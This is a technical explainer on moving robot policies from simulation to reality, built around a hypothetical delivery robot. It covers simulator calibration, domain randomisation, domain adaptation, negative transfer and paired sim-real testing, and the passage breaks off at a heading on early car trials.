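Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to compare 1,000 policies, each of which would complete 80% of real deliveries. The simulator's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best simulated score will be about 96%, but that policy will still complete only 80% of real deliveries. The 16-point overestimate comes entirely from choosing the policy with the highest score. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it repeatedly adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score.

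The error can be an ordinary simplification. Simulators usually check for collisions using simple shapes, and the company's simulator might represent each pedestrian as an upright cylinder. Passing close by saves time, so training favours routes that clear the cylinder by two centimetres. The same route could hit a shopping bag that a real pedestrian is carrying. More training won't fix this, because the policy already does what earns the most reward.

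Calibration removes some errors of this kind. Randomisation makes others harder to exploit, because a trick that works at only one value of friction no longer works reliably when the friction changes in every episode. Randomisation does not help with the shopping bag if every simulated pedestrian is still a cylinder.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes PACE, a complete procedure for doing this with legged robots.

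They first hang the robot in the air with its legs free, because unmeasured ground forces would distort the estimates. They then swing all the joints back and forth in a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily from 0.1 Hz. It reaches 10 Hz on robots whose structure can take it, but only 2 Hz on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 53 kilograms. The robot's own sensors record the joint angles 400 times a second, and about 20 seconds of motion is enough.

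Next, they replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters *p*, and compare the joint angles *q* at the *k* recorded moments:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2$$

A robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters: inertia, damping, friction and angle offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. An evolutionary search keeps the parameter sets that fit best, draws the next batch around them, and repeats. This takes 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics card. For ANYmal and a second large robot, Tytan, the search gave a delay of 7.5 milliseconds.

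Finally, they tested the fitted simulator on motion that the search had not used. On Tytan, they fitted the parameters with one setting of the joint controllers, then changed to a much stiffer setting, and the simulated and real motion still matched.

That last test is essential because several sets of parameters can fit the same recording. For example, the company might push its delivery robot so that its acceleration (in m/s²) always numerically equals its speed (in m/s). The force needed is mass times acceleration plus drag coefficient times speed, so the recording determines only the sum of the mass and the drag coefficient. A mass of 30 kg with a drag coefficient of 10 kg/s and a mass of 25 kg with 15 kg/s both fit perfectly. But if the robot then coasts from 1.5 m/s, it rolls 4.5 metres with the first pair and 2.5 metres with the second.

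Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, work out how an error in one parameter leaks into another. In their example, a command $u_t$ moves an object with strength θ while damping φ resists its velocity $\dot x_t$. If the estimate of φ is wrong by Δφ, the best-fitting θ is wrong on average by

$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\varphi\,\frac{\sum_t u_t\,\dot x_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

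Pushing harder doesn't help if the velocity rises along with the push. The numerator has to be small, so the recording should alternate between phases in which the object mostly accelerates and phases in which it mostly cruises. Shin and colleagues simulated both kinds of recording. Both fits were close to the noise floor, but only the alternating recording gave the right parameters and good predictions of new motion. A low fitting error is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is right.

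Their method designs such recordings automatically for robots with dozens of parameters. It scores a planned motion by how much of each parameter's effect could not be reproduced by changing the other parameters. It also divides a ten-second recording into five segments so that each can isolate different parameters.

The benefit on real hardware has been modest so far. On a Booster K1 humanoid, the fitted simulator's error in predicting new motion was 14.4% lower than the original simulator's. Ordinary movements, with no special design, had already reduced this error by 11.9%. Shin and colleagues report that improvements in controlling the real K1 remain limited, possibly because too few parameters can be estimated from its onboard sensors.

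A fitted parameter can also absorb errors from elsewhere in the model, so its value may not match the physical quantity it is named after. In one of Tytan's hip joints, the fitted inertia was about four times the value that Bjelonic and colleagues expected from the motor and its firmware. They attribute the excess partly to the design files, which understate the inertia of the leg's segments, particularly the thigh. This does no harm while the robot is unchanged, but it could lead to wrong predictions once someone changes the leg or adds a load.

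Adjusting a simulator's parameters cannot correct errors caused by equations of the wrong form, as when the simulator treats a flexible arm as rigid. Engineers can instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real motion and add its output to the simulator as a correction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for friction, soft robot arms and the aerodynamics of fast quadrotors. A correction learned from flights in calm air may be badly wrong in a gust.

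### Randomising what remains uncertain

Calibration suits quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as the mass of a leg. Other quantities differ from street to street and from hour to hour, and for these a single accurate value would be the wrong thing to put in the simulator. In domain randomisation, engineers draw the simulator's parameters ξ afresh for each episode from a distribution *p* and look for the policy with the best average return:

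$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

The hard part is choosing the ranges. Take a delivery robot that brakes at one fixed distance from a pedestrian, whatever the surface. To stop half a metre short at 1.5 m/s with deceleration *a*, it must brake at 0.5 + 1.125/*a* metres. If it has to pass on every simulated pavement, the slipperiest one determines the distance:

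| Simulated deceleration (m/s²) | Robot brakes at | Distance left on wet leaves (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.95 m | 0.20 m (fails) |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.25 m | 0.50 m (just passes) |
| 0.3 to 3.5 | 4.25 m | 3.50 m (passes) |

With the narrow range, the robot passes every simulated test but fails on the street. With the widest range, which includes sheet ice, it is safe on the leaves but would hardly move on a busy pavement, because someone is nearly always within 4.25 metres.

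The objective rewards the best average performance, so the robot doesn't have to pass everywhere. If decelerations are spread evenly from 1.5 to 3.5 m/s², a robot that brakes at 1.1 metres fails on the slipperiest 19% of pavements. Training will still select this behaviour if the time it saves elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Adversarial training puts more weight on bad conditions by training a second policy to apply the disturbances that most disrupt the first.

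*ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic skills for zero-shot transfer, randomises sensor noise, surface friction and sudden pushes, and varies the masses of the robot's parts only slightly. It limits the variation because too much can make policies overly conservative or overly aggressive.

*AffordSim* (2026), a data generator and benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a small experiment on how widely to vary an object's position in simulation. The task was to pick up a banana and put it on a plate, and in the real tests the banana's position varied within a 10-centimetre window. Pi 0.5, the most successful of five models, succeeded in 1 of 10 real trials when the simulated position was fixed, 3 when it varied within a 10-centimetre window, 5 with 20 centimetres and 4 with 30. The wider windows also came with more training demonstrations, so width was not the only difference. The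 drop from 5 successes to 4 is no evidence that 30 centimetres was too wide. The improvement up to 20 centimetres is more believable, since three of the other models improved too.

Engineers also have to choose what to vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting, background or clutter. Varying all of them worked best. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised success rates on real robots by roughly another 3–8%.

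Engineers can estimate the ranges from recorded real data or let an algorithm widen them during training. OpenAI researchers took the second approach in 2019 with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with little variation and extends the ranges as the policy succeeds. For the delivery robot, the simulated pavements would start out dry and become gradually more slippery as it learned to stop on them. The robot would not face sheet ice at the start of training, but the algorithm widens the ranges based on success in simulation, without information about which conditions occur on real streets.

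### What theory says about randomisation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask how much performance a robot loses by training on a whole family of simulators. They assume that exactly one simulator in the family matches the real system, but nobody knows which one. Their "sim-to-real gap" is the difference in real-world performance between the best possible policy and the one that randomisation produces. This differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy in two environments.

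Suppose there are M simulators, and define a policy's loss in each one as the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own return. If some policy has a loss of at most C in every simulator, its total loss is at most MC. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its total loss is also at most MC. Since no loss is negative, its loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC too.

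The rest of the argument is about finding a policy with a small C. One that works is to spend some time finding out which simulator this is and then act accordingly, and this takes memory. A robot without memory brakes at the same distance on every surface. A robot with memory can notice that its last gentle stop took longer than usual and leave more room at the next one. Chen and colleagues show that over H steps the loss is at most of the order of

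$$D\sqrt{M^3\,H\log(MH)}$$

where D is a limit on how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running. If every two simulators differ clearly in some situation, the total loss grows even more slowly, at about the cube of log H. Without that condition, no policy can avoid a loss of the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ in the worst case.

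For continuous ranges, the number of simulators is infinite, and the bound depends on what fraction of them resemble the real system. Roughly, C is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. If 5% of the simulated pavements behave like the real pavement, C is multiplied by 20. Doubling the range with conditions that never occur raises this factor to 40, so the bound gets worse as the ranges get wider. A narrower range improves the bound only if it still includes the real system.

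The result helps to explain why randomisation works, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim because the bound takes too long to become informative. Even with only ten simulators and a D of ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops below the worst possible loss only after 100,000 steps, which is nearly three hours of driving at ten decisions a second.

The limit D is a bigger problem because it requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, so every mistake must be reversible. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can be of the same order as the worst possible loss. The assumption holds for a robot arm that can pick up a block it misplaced, but not for a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian before it has learned to brake earlier on wet leaves. The theory therefore doesn't cover irreversible accidents, which are what a safety claim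 is about.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that training finds the best policy for the family. Most robots take continuous commands, but *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), an experiment in balancing a pendulum on a moving cart, observes that all known bounds of this type seem to need a finite set of actions.

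### From coloured blocks to running robots

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made the idea popular with a deliberately unrealistic simulator. They trained a network to locate simple objects, such as cones and cubes, on a table. In every training image they changed the lights, the objects' positions, the number of distracting objects and the image noise, and covered everything in random colours, gradients and chequered patterns. They also moved the simulated camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 centimetre box. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the real world might look to the network like one more variation.

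Tobin and colleagues tested their network, trained only on simulated images, on 480 real webcam images, 60 for each of eight objects. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres, against 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. They considered the real-world accuracy comparable to that of traditional methods. But for a partly hidden tetrahedron, the mean error was 3.2 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5.8, so some of the errors must have been very large. All the real images came from one camera position.

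Other early results were weaker. *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022) mentions a visual navigation model, also trained with randomisation, that succeeded in 72% of simulated attempts and 46% of real ones.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used automatic domain randomisation to train a humanoid robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Existing software chose the moves, so the difficulty lay in sensing the cube and turning its faces without dropping it. The team trained the policy and the vision system only in simulation. The policy had a memory, and they found clear signs that it was adapting to the particular hand and cube while it ran, much as Chen and colleagues later suggested on theoretical grounds.

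The project also needed a good deal of conventional engineering. When the team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the two outer joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand one bent before the other. The team added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted their parameters to recordings, which improved performance considerably. Randomising the old parameters would probably not have been enough, because none of them made the joints bend in sequence.

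The real hand also kept breaking, unlike the simulated one. Akkaya and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to strengthen parts that had failed over time. A larger pulley more than tripled the life of one wrist tendon, and better tensioners extended the average life of the finger tendons five- to tenfold. The team also set the motor limits manually because this prevented damage better than their automatic methods.

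Swift, a racing drone, beat human champions in 2022, and its developers published the results in 2023. Aljalbout and colleagues count Swift as a success for both system identification and domain randomisation.

PACE, from 2025, is among the best evidence for careful calibration. Bjelonic and colleagues trained walking policies without randomising the robot's own dynamics, though they still varied ground friction, terrain and random pushes. When they trained ANYmal in a simulator based only on the robot's design files, it lost control within about three seconds of walking forwards, and a safety crane had to catch it. After they calibrated the simulator with 20 seconds of data, ANYmal walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. It later covered 4.1 kilometres of a running track on one battery charge, and another robot, Tytan, covered 6.1. Minimal, a four-kilogram robot, climbed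 20 stairs in 46 seconds.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on calibration and how much on randomisation. Tobin and colleagues favoured randomisation partly because calibration is slow and error-prone. Shin and colleagues object that wide ranges make policies too cautious. PACE supports their view for the robot's own body, because it needed little data and no test stand. But a delivery company can't calibrate every pavement in a city, so it would still have to randomise the friction.

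### Effects that nobody put into the simulator

Bjelonic and colleagues also trained ANYmal to run. In simulation it reached about 4 m/s, but the real robot peaked at around 3 m/s because its battery supplied at most 32 amperes. The calibration data presumably did not reveal this limit, since swinging the legs in the air takes much less current than running. The robot was slower than expected and nobody was hurt, but a similar limit on a vehicle's brakes would be more serious.

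Randomising the existing parameters more widely would not have revealed the current limit, because none of them represented it. The *Physical AI* survey that insists on direct testing similarly notes that automatic randomisation adapts only the parameters engineers have selected. If no member of the family includes the effect, the real system is outside the family and the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

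Aljalbout et al. and Tobin et al. list many effects that simulators commonly leave out, including wear, heat, play in the gears, bending parts and the flow of air or water. Random pushes during simulated training can stand in for some of them. A robot that has learned to recover from a push may also cope with a gust of wind or a loose paving stone. But short pushes are a poor substitute for a lasting change, such as permanently weaker brakes.

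The delivery robot might have such a problem. Suppose it brakes by using its motors as generators, which send current back into the battery. A full battery can't accept much current, so the robot brakes worst in its first few minutes out of the depot. If the simulated battery can always accept the current, the robot could stop in time on a million simulated pavements, from dry stone to sheet ice, without the company ever testing the weak braking it has every morning.

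## Adapting the policy with real data

A few mornings of braking tests outside the depot would reveal the weak brakes that a million simulated stops did not. Real data can correct errors the engineers never thought of, but some kinds take much more work to collect than others. Unlabelled street footage takes little, because an operator only has to steer the robot around with its camera running. Labelled images, human demonstrations and staged encounters with pedestrians take far more. A robot can also collect data while delivering parcels, but its mistakes then have real consequences.

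### Reweighting simulated examples

If one in five simulated pavements is icy but only one in two hundred real ones is, engineers can make each icy example count for less. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, write the expected loss in the target domain as a weighted average over the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

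The loss ℓ measures how wrong model h is on one example, and the ratio is that example's importance weight. Here the weight is 0.025 for icy pavements and about 1.24 for the rest.

Without street labels, engineers cannot estimate this ratio for pairs of inputs and labels, so they assume covariate shift, which reduces the ratio to P_T(x)/P_S(x). They can estimate this simpler ratio with a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on an equal mix of both domains and gives an image probability D of coming from the street, the image's weight is D/(1 − D).

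The simulator also has to produce every kind of input that occurs on the street, and often enough, because weighting can't make up for images that are missing. If children at dusk appear in one street image in 1,000 but only one simulated image in 100,000, each simulated image of them gets a weight of 100, and a million simulated images include only about ten of them.

Reweighting can make a model worse, even with plenty of data. In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases that look the same in the training data, but reweighting succeeds completely in one and fails completely in the other. Suppose the delivery robot judges grip by how shiny a surface is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its model can only choose a cutoff, treating duller surfaces as safe and shinier ones as slippery. Simulated surfaces are spread evenly over the scale. Those below 0.85 grip well, those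 between 0.85 and 0.95 are wet and slippery, and those above 0.95 are polished tiles that grip. The best cutoff is 0.85, where the model is wrong only about the tiles, an error of 5%.

Suppose every real surface is shinier than 0.95. Reweighting gives zero weight to all the simulated surfaces except the tiles, so the cut moves to 1 and the model predicts good grip everywhere. The target error falls from 100% to zero if the real surfaces are also polished tiles, but rises from zero to 100% if they are ice, and the robot then brakes too late. The unlabelled readings are the same in both cases, and the joint error λ is small (0.10 for tiles and 0.05 for ice).

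Ice arguably violates covariate shift, since the same shininess means grip in the simulator and no grip on the street. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this violation by interleaving the real and simulated readings, like the alternating points described earlier. Even then, the engineers can't tell the two cases apart.

### Aligning features and translating images

Feature alignment changes how the model represents its inputs. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a network F turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. A classifier C predicts the label from the features, and a discriminator D guesses which domain they came from. Training solves

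$$\min_{F,C}\max_{D}\;L_{\text{class}}(F,C)+\mu\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\log D(F(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\log(1-D(F(x)))\big]\Big)$$

The discriminator raises the term in brackets by telling the domains apart, while F lowers it by making them look alike. The constant μ weights this term relative to classification. The method assumes that images with the same features have the same correct label in both domains.

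Alignment can break that assumption even where a perfect model exists. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere, so a single rule is right in both domains and λ is zero. Suppose F adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. However, source points with label 1 now lie above ½, and target points with label 1 lie below it. Any classifier using these features is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect in the simulator is wrong about every street input.

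Alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1 here, and we could detect the increase only with target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that learning aligned features can introduce error that nobody can observe.

Aligning features also causes errors when the classes have different frequencies in simulation and reality. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of simulated images and 50% of images from a busy street. A detector that makes no errors in simulation reports a pedestrian in 10% of simulated images. If its features are perfectly aligned, they have the same distribution in both domains, so it also reports a pedestrian in only 10% of street images. It therefore misses pedestrians in at least 40% of street images, or at least 80% of those that contain one. If the frequencies were reversed, at least 40% of street images would produce false alarms.

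Zhao and colleagues prove a general version:

$$e_S+e_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first distance compares the class frequencies, and the second compares the features. The bound holds whenever the first is at least as large as the second. With perfect alignment the second is zero, and the bound then implies a combined error of at least about 7% for the busy street. The direct count gives 40%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

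Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept improving. An engineer without target labels would see only the source accuracy improving and would keep training. Matching the simulator's class frequencies to those on the street would remove this particular problem, but the engineer would first have to find out what the street frequencies are.

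In image translation, a generator network redraws each simulated image to look real, while a discriminator network is trained to tell the redrawn images from real ones. Each redrawn image keeps its original label, which assumes that redrawing preserves whatever determines the label. If half of the simulated images contain pedestrians but only a tenth of the real ones do, the generator can match the real images perfectly only by removing the pedestrians from four in five of the simulated images that contain them. A detector trained on the redrawn images would then learn from empty pavements labelled "pedestrian".

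Aljalbout and colleagues point out that domain adaptation in robotics mainly adapts the policy to different observations, and not necessarily to different dynamics. Even if the simulated leaves look real, the robot still has to learn that it needs twice the distance to stop on them.

### How much weight real labels should get

Once the company has some labelled street images, it can minimise the weighted sum introduced earlier, α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. In the paper that introduced the target-error bound, Ben-David and colleagues work out how the best α depends on the data. A larger α reduces the harm from differences between the domains but makes the result depend more on a small sample.

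Let $n_T$ and $n_S$ be the numbers of labels, d the VC dimension, and A the total mismatch, which consists of half the estimated divergence, its sampling term and λ. If $n_T \ge d/A^2$, the α that minimises their bound is 1, meaning that the learner should ignore the simulator. Otherwise it is

$$\alpha^*=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{n_T}{n_T+n_S}\left(1+\frac{n_S}{\sqrt{(d/A^2)(n_S+n_T)-n_S n_T}}\right)\right\}$$

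With no mismatch, the formula gives every example equal weight, so α is the real data's share of the labels. The table uses 10,000 simulated labels and d = 1,601, the value in Ben-David and colleagues' experiments with product reviews. Their illustration uses a mismatch of 0.715, and the table also includes a mismatch of 0.1 for comparison.

| Real labels | Share of all labels | Best α, mismatch 0.1 | Best α, mismatch 0.715 |
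|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |

At the larger mismatch, the best α switches to 1 at about 3,130 real labels. With more real labels than that, even an unlimited amount of simulator data would make the bound worse. With fewer, adding simulator data lowers the best α. For a million simulated labels and 500 real ones, the best α is about 0.01, which still gives each real label about 20 times the weight of a simulated one.

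The formula is only a rough guide because it minimises a worst-case bound and ignores constants. It also requires a value for λ, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. For product reviews they treated λ as negligible, and the α that minimised their approximate bound still gave low test error in each comparison.

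### Fine-tuning and joint training

In fine-tuning, engineers start from the parameters $\theta_S$ learned in simulation and continue training on real data alone. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{real}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_S\|^2$$

The assumption is that a good real-world policy lies close to the simulated one. With a small κ and few real examples, the policy can fit those examples and lose what it learned in simulation. If all 40 real encounters took place in daylight, fine-tuning may make it perform worse at night. A large κ preserves the policy's mistakes from simulation along with its useful behaviour.

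Joint training, or co-training, uses both data sets throughout. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, applied it to policies that imitate human demonstrations. Each training example comes from simulation with a fixed probability and from real data otherwise. (Roboticists usually call the probability of a simulated example α, the reverse of Ben-David and colleagues' convention.)

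Maddukuri and colleagues trained a robot arm and a humanoid on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. Each robot had three tasks, such as moving objects from a kitchen counter to a sink for the arm and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl for the humanoid. People gave 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 per task for the humanoid. Software turned a few dozen simulated demonstrations per task into thousands by cutting them into segments and rearranging these for new object positions. Adding the simulation data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. The researchers found that the mixing probability, which sets how often training uses simulated rather than real data, was crucial.

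*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a robot hand that moves objects between fingers with adjustable friction. Averaged over five objects, the success rate was 32.0% with simulation data only, 54.0% with real data only and 71.3% with both. For one object, the experimenters kept the number of simulated demonstrations at 10,000 and varied the number of real ones. Success levelled off after 200 real demonstrations, at a maximum of 93.3% with both kinds of data and 73.3% with real data alone. The policy trained on both still failed about once in 15 attempts.

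*HyperSim* (2026), a framework for robot manipulation, sets the probability of drawing a simulated example only slightly below 1 when real data are scarce. This agrees with the small α calculated above for 500 real labels and a million simulated ones.

Joint training works best when the simulated and real data demonstrate the same behaviour. Suppose simulated demonstrations teach the delivery robot to brake 0.9 metres from a pedestrian, while real ones on wet leaves teach it to brake at 1.25 metres. If the policy can't distinguish the two situations and training minimises squared error, it will learn the weighted average of the two distances. With 90% of the weight on real data, that average is 1.215 metres, so the robot stops 0.465 metres from the pedestrian on wet leaves and fails the city's half-metre test. It would have passed if trained on the real demonstrations alone.

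### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Real trials can also improve the simulator in which the policy trains. The learned corrections mentioned earlier have a simple form. If $f_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ is the next state that the simulator predicts and $s'$ the one that engineers recorded, they fit a network $g_\phi$ to the difference:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\big\|s'_i-f_{\text{sim}}(s_i,a_i)-g_\phi(s_i,a_i)\big\|^2$$

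Aljalbout and colleagues also describe correcting the simulated policy's commands. In one version, a network converts each command into one that produces the intended movement on the real robot. If the delivery robot's real brakes were weaker than the simulated ones, the network would command harder braking, up to the brakes' limit.

These corrections are unreliable outside the recorded situations, and retraining can lead the policy into situations that were not recorded. Engineers can collect new recordings after each round of retraining. They can also use an approach from the survey and penalise simulated experience that differs greatly from real dynamics, which keeps the policy closer to what the data support.

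### Adapting during operation

Some conditions change too often for the policy to be retrained each time. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a widely used method, instead trains a policy to respond to an estimate of its current conditions. In simulation, an encoder compresses true values such as friction and mass into a short code $z_t$, which the policy receives along with its observations. These true values aren't available on the real robot, so a second network learns to estimate the code from recent observations and commands by minimising $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$. During deployment, both networks stay fixed, and the policy adapts through changes in the estimate $\hat z_t$.

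This approach assumes that real conditions resemble some of the simulated ones and that recent experience is enough to identify which ones. The delivery robot learns little about its brakes while rolling at a steady speed. If a pedestrian steps out before the robot has braked that morning, its estimate can't reflect how the full battery affects braking.

Other systems keep learning from each new result. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning*, study predictors that start with source data and receive target examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ one at a time. They measure the expected regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor $b^*$ that knows the true target distribution:

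$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(b_k,Z_k)-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(b^*_k,Z_k)\right]$$

They also cover targets that change over time, as pavements do between summer and autumn. The predictor starts from a prior, which is a set of assumptions about the source and target made before seeing the data. Wu and colleagues show that an unsuitable prior leads to negative transfer. For example, if the company's prior allows only decelerations between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s² because the simulator never produced any others, no number of slow stops on wet leaves can move the estimate to 1.5 m/s².

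Low regret, like the averages discussed earlier, can hide a few serious mistakes at the start. For the delivery robot, one of these could be a collision.

### Measuring negative transfer

Several of the failures above are cases of negative transfer. Wang and colleagues define it for a particular learning algorithm A, with source data S and target data T. It occurs when

$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big)>R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

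where $R_T$ is the expected loss on the target and ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The left side minus the right is the measure of harm mentioned earlier, the negative transfer gap. The definition has to fix the algorithm, because the best possible algorithm could always ignore harmful source data and would never suffer negative transfer.

Wang and colleagues identify the algorithm, the difference between the domains, and the number of target labels as three factors behind negative transfer. Zhang and colleagues add poor data quality in either domain. The number of target labels matters because more labels also improve the model that uses no source data, which leaves less room for the source data to help. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used DANN to transfer from online product photographs to camera images of 31 kinds of object. With labels for 10% of the target training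 images, the source data raised accuracy by 28.4 percentage points. With 30%, the gain was 1.5 points, and with 50%, the source data lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, to 84.5%.

They also tested transfer from 152,000 computer-generated images to real ones in 12 categories, using unlabelled real images and at most three labelled ones per category. To make negative transfer easier to see, they added noise to about 70% of the synthetic images and, independently, replaced about 70% of the labels with random ones. All six deep-learning methods did worse with the synthetic images than with the real images alone, by 4.2 to 7.3 percentage points. An ordinary simulator doesn't scramble its labels like this, so the experiment shows that the harm can happen but not how often it does.

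Corrupting only the images caused no negative transfer in a test with two similar domains. This fits the theory, because wrong labels change what the model learns about the correct answer. Wang and colleagues reduced negative transfer by weighting each source example with a discriminator that takes both its label and its image as input. Five of the six methods then did better with the synthetic data than without it, but the discriminator needs labelled target examples.

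Zhang and colleagues review ways to predict negative transfer from how similar the source and target domains are. One common measure compares the average features of the two domains, and others use a domain classifier. Engineers can then pool the data if similarity is high, take precautions if it is moderate and refuse to transfer if it is low. But a measure based only on inputs can miss differences in the correct answers, as with the polished tiles and the ice.

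Negative transfer is defined by comparing two losses on the target domain, so the company could detect it reliably only by training its detector with and without simulator data and comparing the two versions on labelled street images that neither had used. If they disagreed on 30% of images, the company could measure the gap between them to within about 3.4 percentage points with 1,000 labels.

As with secure transfer, a model can show a favourable gap and still perform poorly. In Wang and colleagues' hardest test without any target labels, DANN classified only 12.9% of images correctly. Its transfer was still positive because the version without source data did little better than guessing.

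### Keeping the test separate from the adaptation

Engineers can't use the same real data both to adapt a policy and to test it independently. Wang and colleagues split their target data in half, one part for training and one for testing. The rule also applies to unlabelled images, because alignment adjusts the features to those particular images, and to data that engineers use only to choose α or decide when to stop training. The best score among the saved versions will probably overstate that version's performance, as with the best of the 1,000 simulated policies earlier, so the company needs fresh trials to measure it.

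Splitting the data randomly into adaptation and test sets may not be enough, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and encounters filmed on the same street share its paving and light. If the robot has to work on new streets, the test should use streets that are not in the adaptation data.

With a method like RMA, the learned parameters stay fixed, so engineers can test the policy and its estimator together, including how they respond to sudden changes in conditions. If the parameters keep changing after the test, the results describe an earlier policy. Suppose the delivery robot passes its test in August by starting to brake 1.25 metres from a pedestrian, just early enough to stop half a metre away on wet leaves. After weeks of dry pavements, it learns that braking at 0.95 metres saves time and still leaves more than half a metre. When the leaves fall, it stops 0.20 metres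 from a pedestrian, although it was certified to stop at least half a metre away.

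## Checking whether simulated failures match real ones

Once the company has stopped changing its policy, it can check the simulator with paired trials, in which engineers run the same test case once in simulation and once in reality. For the delivery robot, one case might be an adult stepping out from behind a parked van on wet leaves. In the real run, a dummy on a motorised platform replaces the adult. The robot passes a run if it stops at least half a metre short of the person or dummy.

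### The four outcomes of a paired trial

The robot can pass both runs, fail both, pass only in simulation (false confidence) or pass only in reality (a false alarm). Suppose the company runs 1,000 paired trials and gets these results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 962 | 18 (false confidence) | 980 |
| Fails in simulation | 18 (false alarms) | 2 | 20 |
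| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The success rate is 98% in both simulation and reality, so the performance gap is zero. Yet the simulator missed 18 of the 20 real failures. Simulated and real outcomes match in 96.4% of trials, but failures are so rare that a simulator that predicted no failures at all would match in 98%.

A simulated pass barely changes how often the company should expect a failure on the street. Of the 980 cases that pass in simulation, 18 (1.8%) fail in reality, compared with 2% of all cases. A simulated failure is more informative, since 2 of the 20 cases that fail in simulation (10%) also fail in reality. Engineers looking for defects could sensibly start with those 20 cases, even though nine in ten would be false alarms.

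The company can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, such as by requiring the robot to stop 0.7 metres short instead of 0.5. In their mapping of 235 driving studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues consider this appropriate when false confidence is the more serious error, but ask researchers to also report the extra false alarms. A stricter threshold helps only if the simulator gets the dangerous cases nearly right. If the simulator leaves out brake failures, the simulated robot will pass even the stricter test in cases where the real robot's brakes fail and it hits someone.

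### Early paired trials with cars

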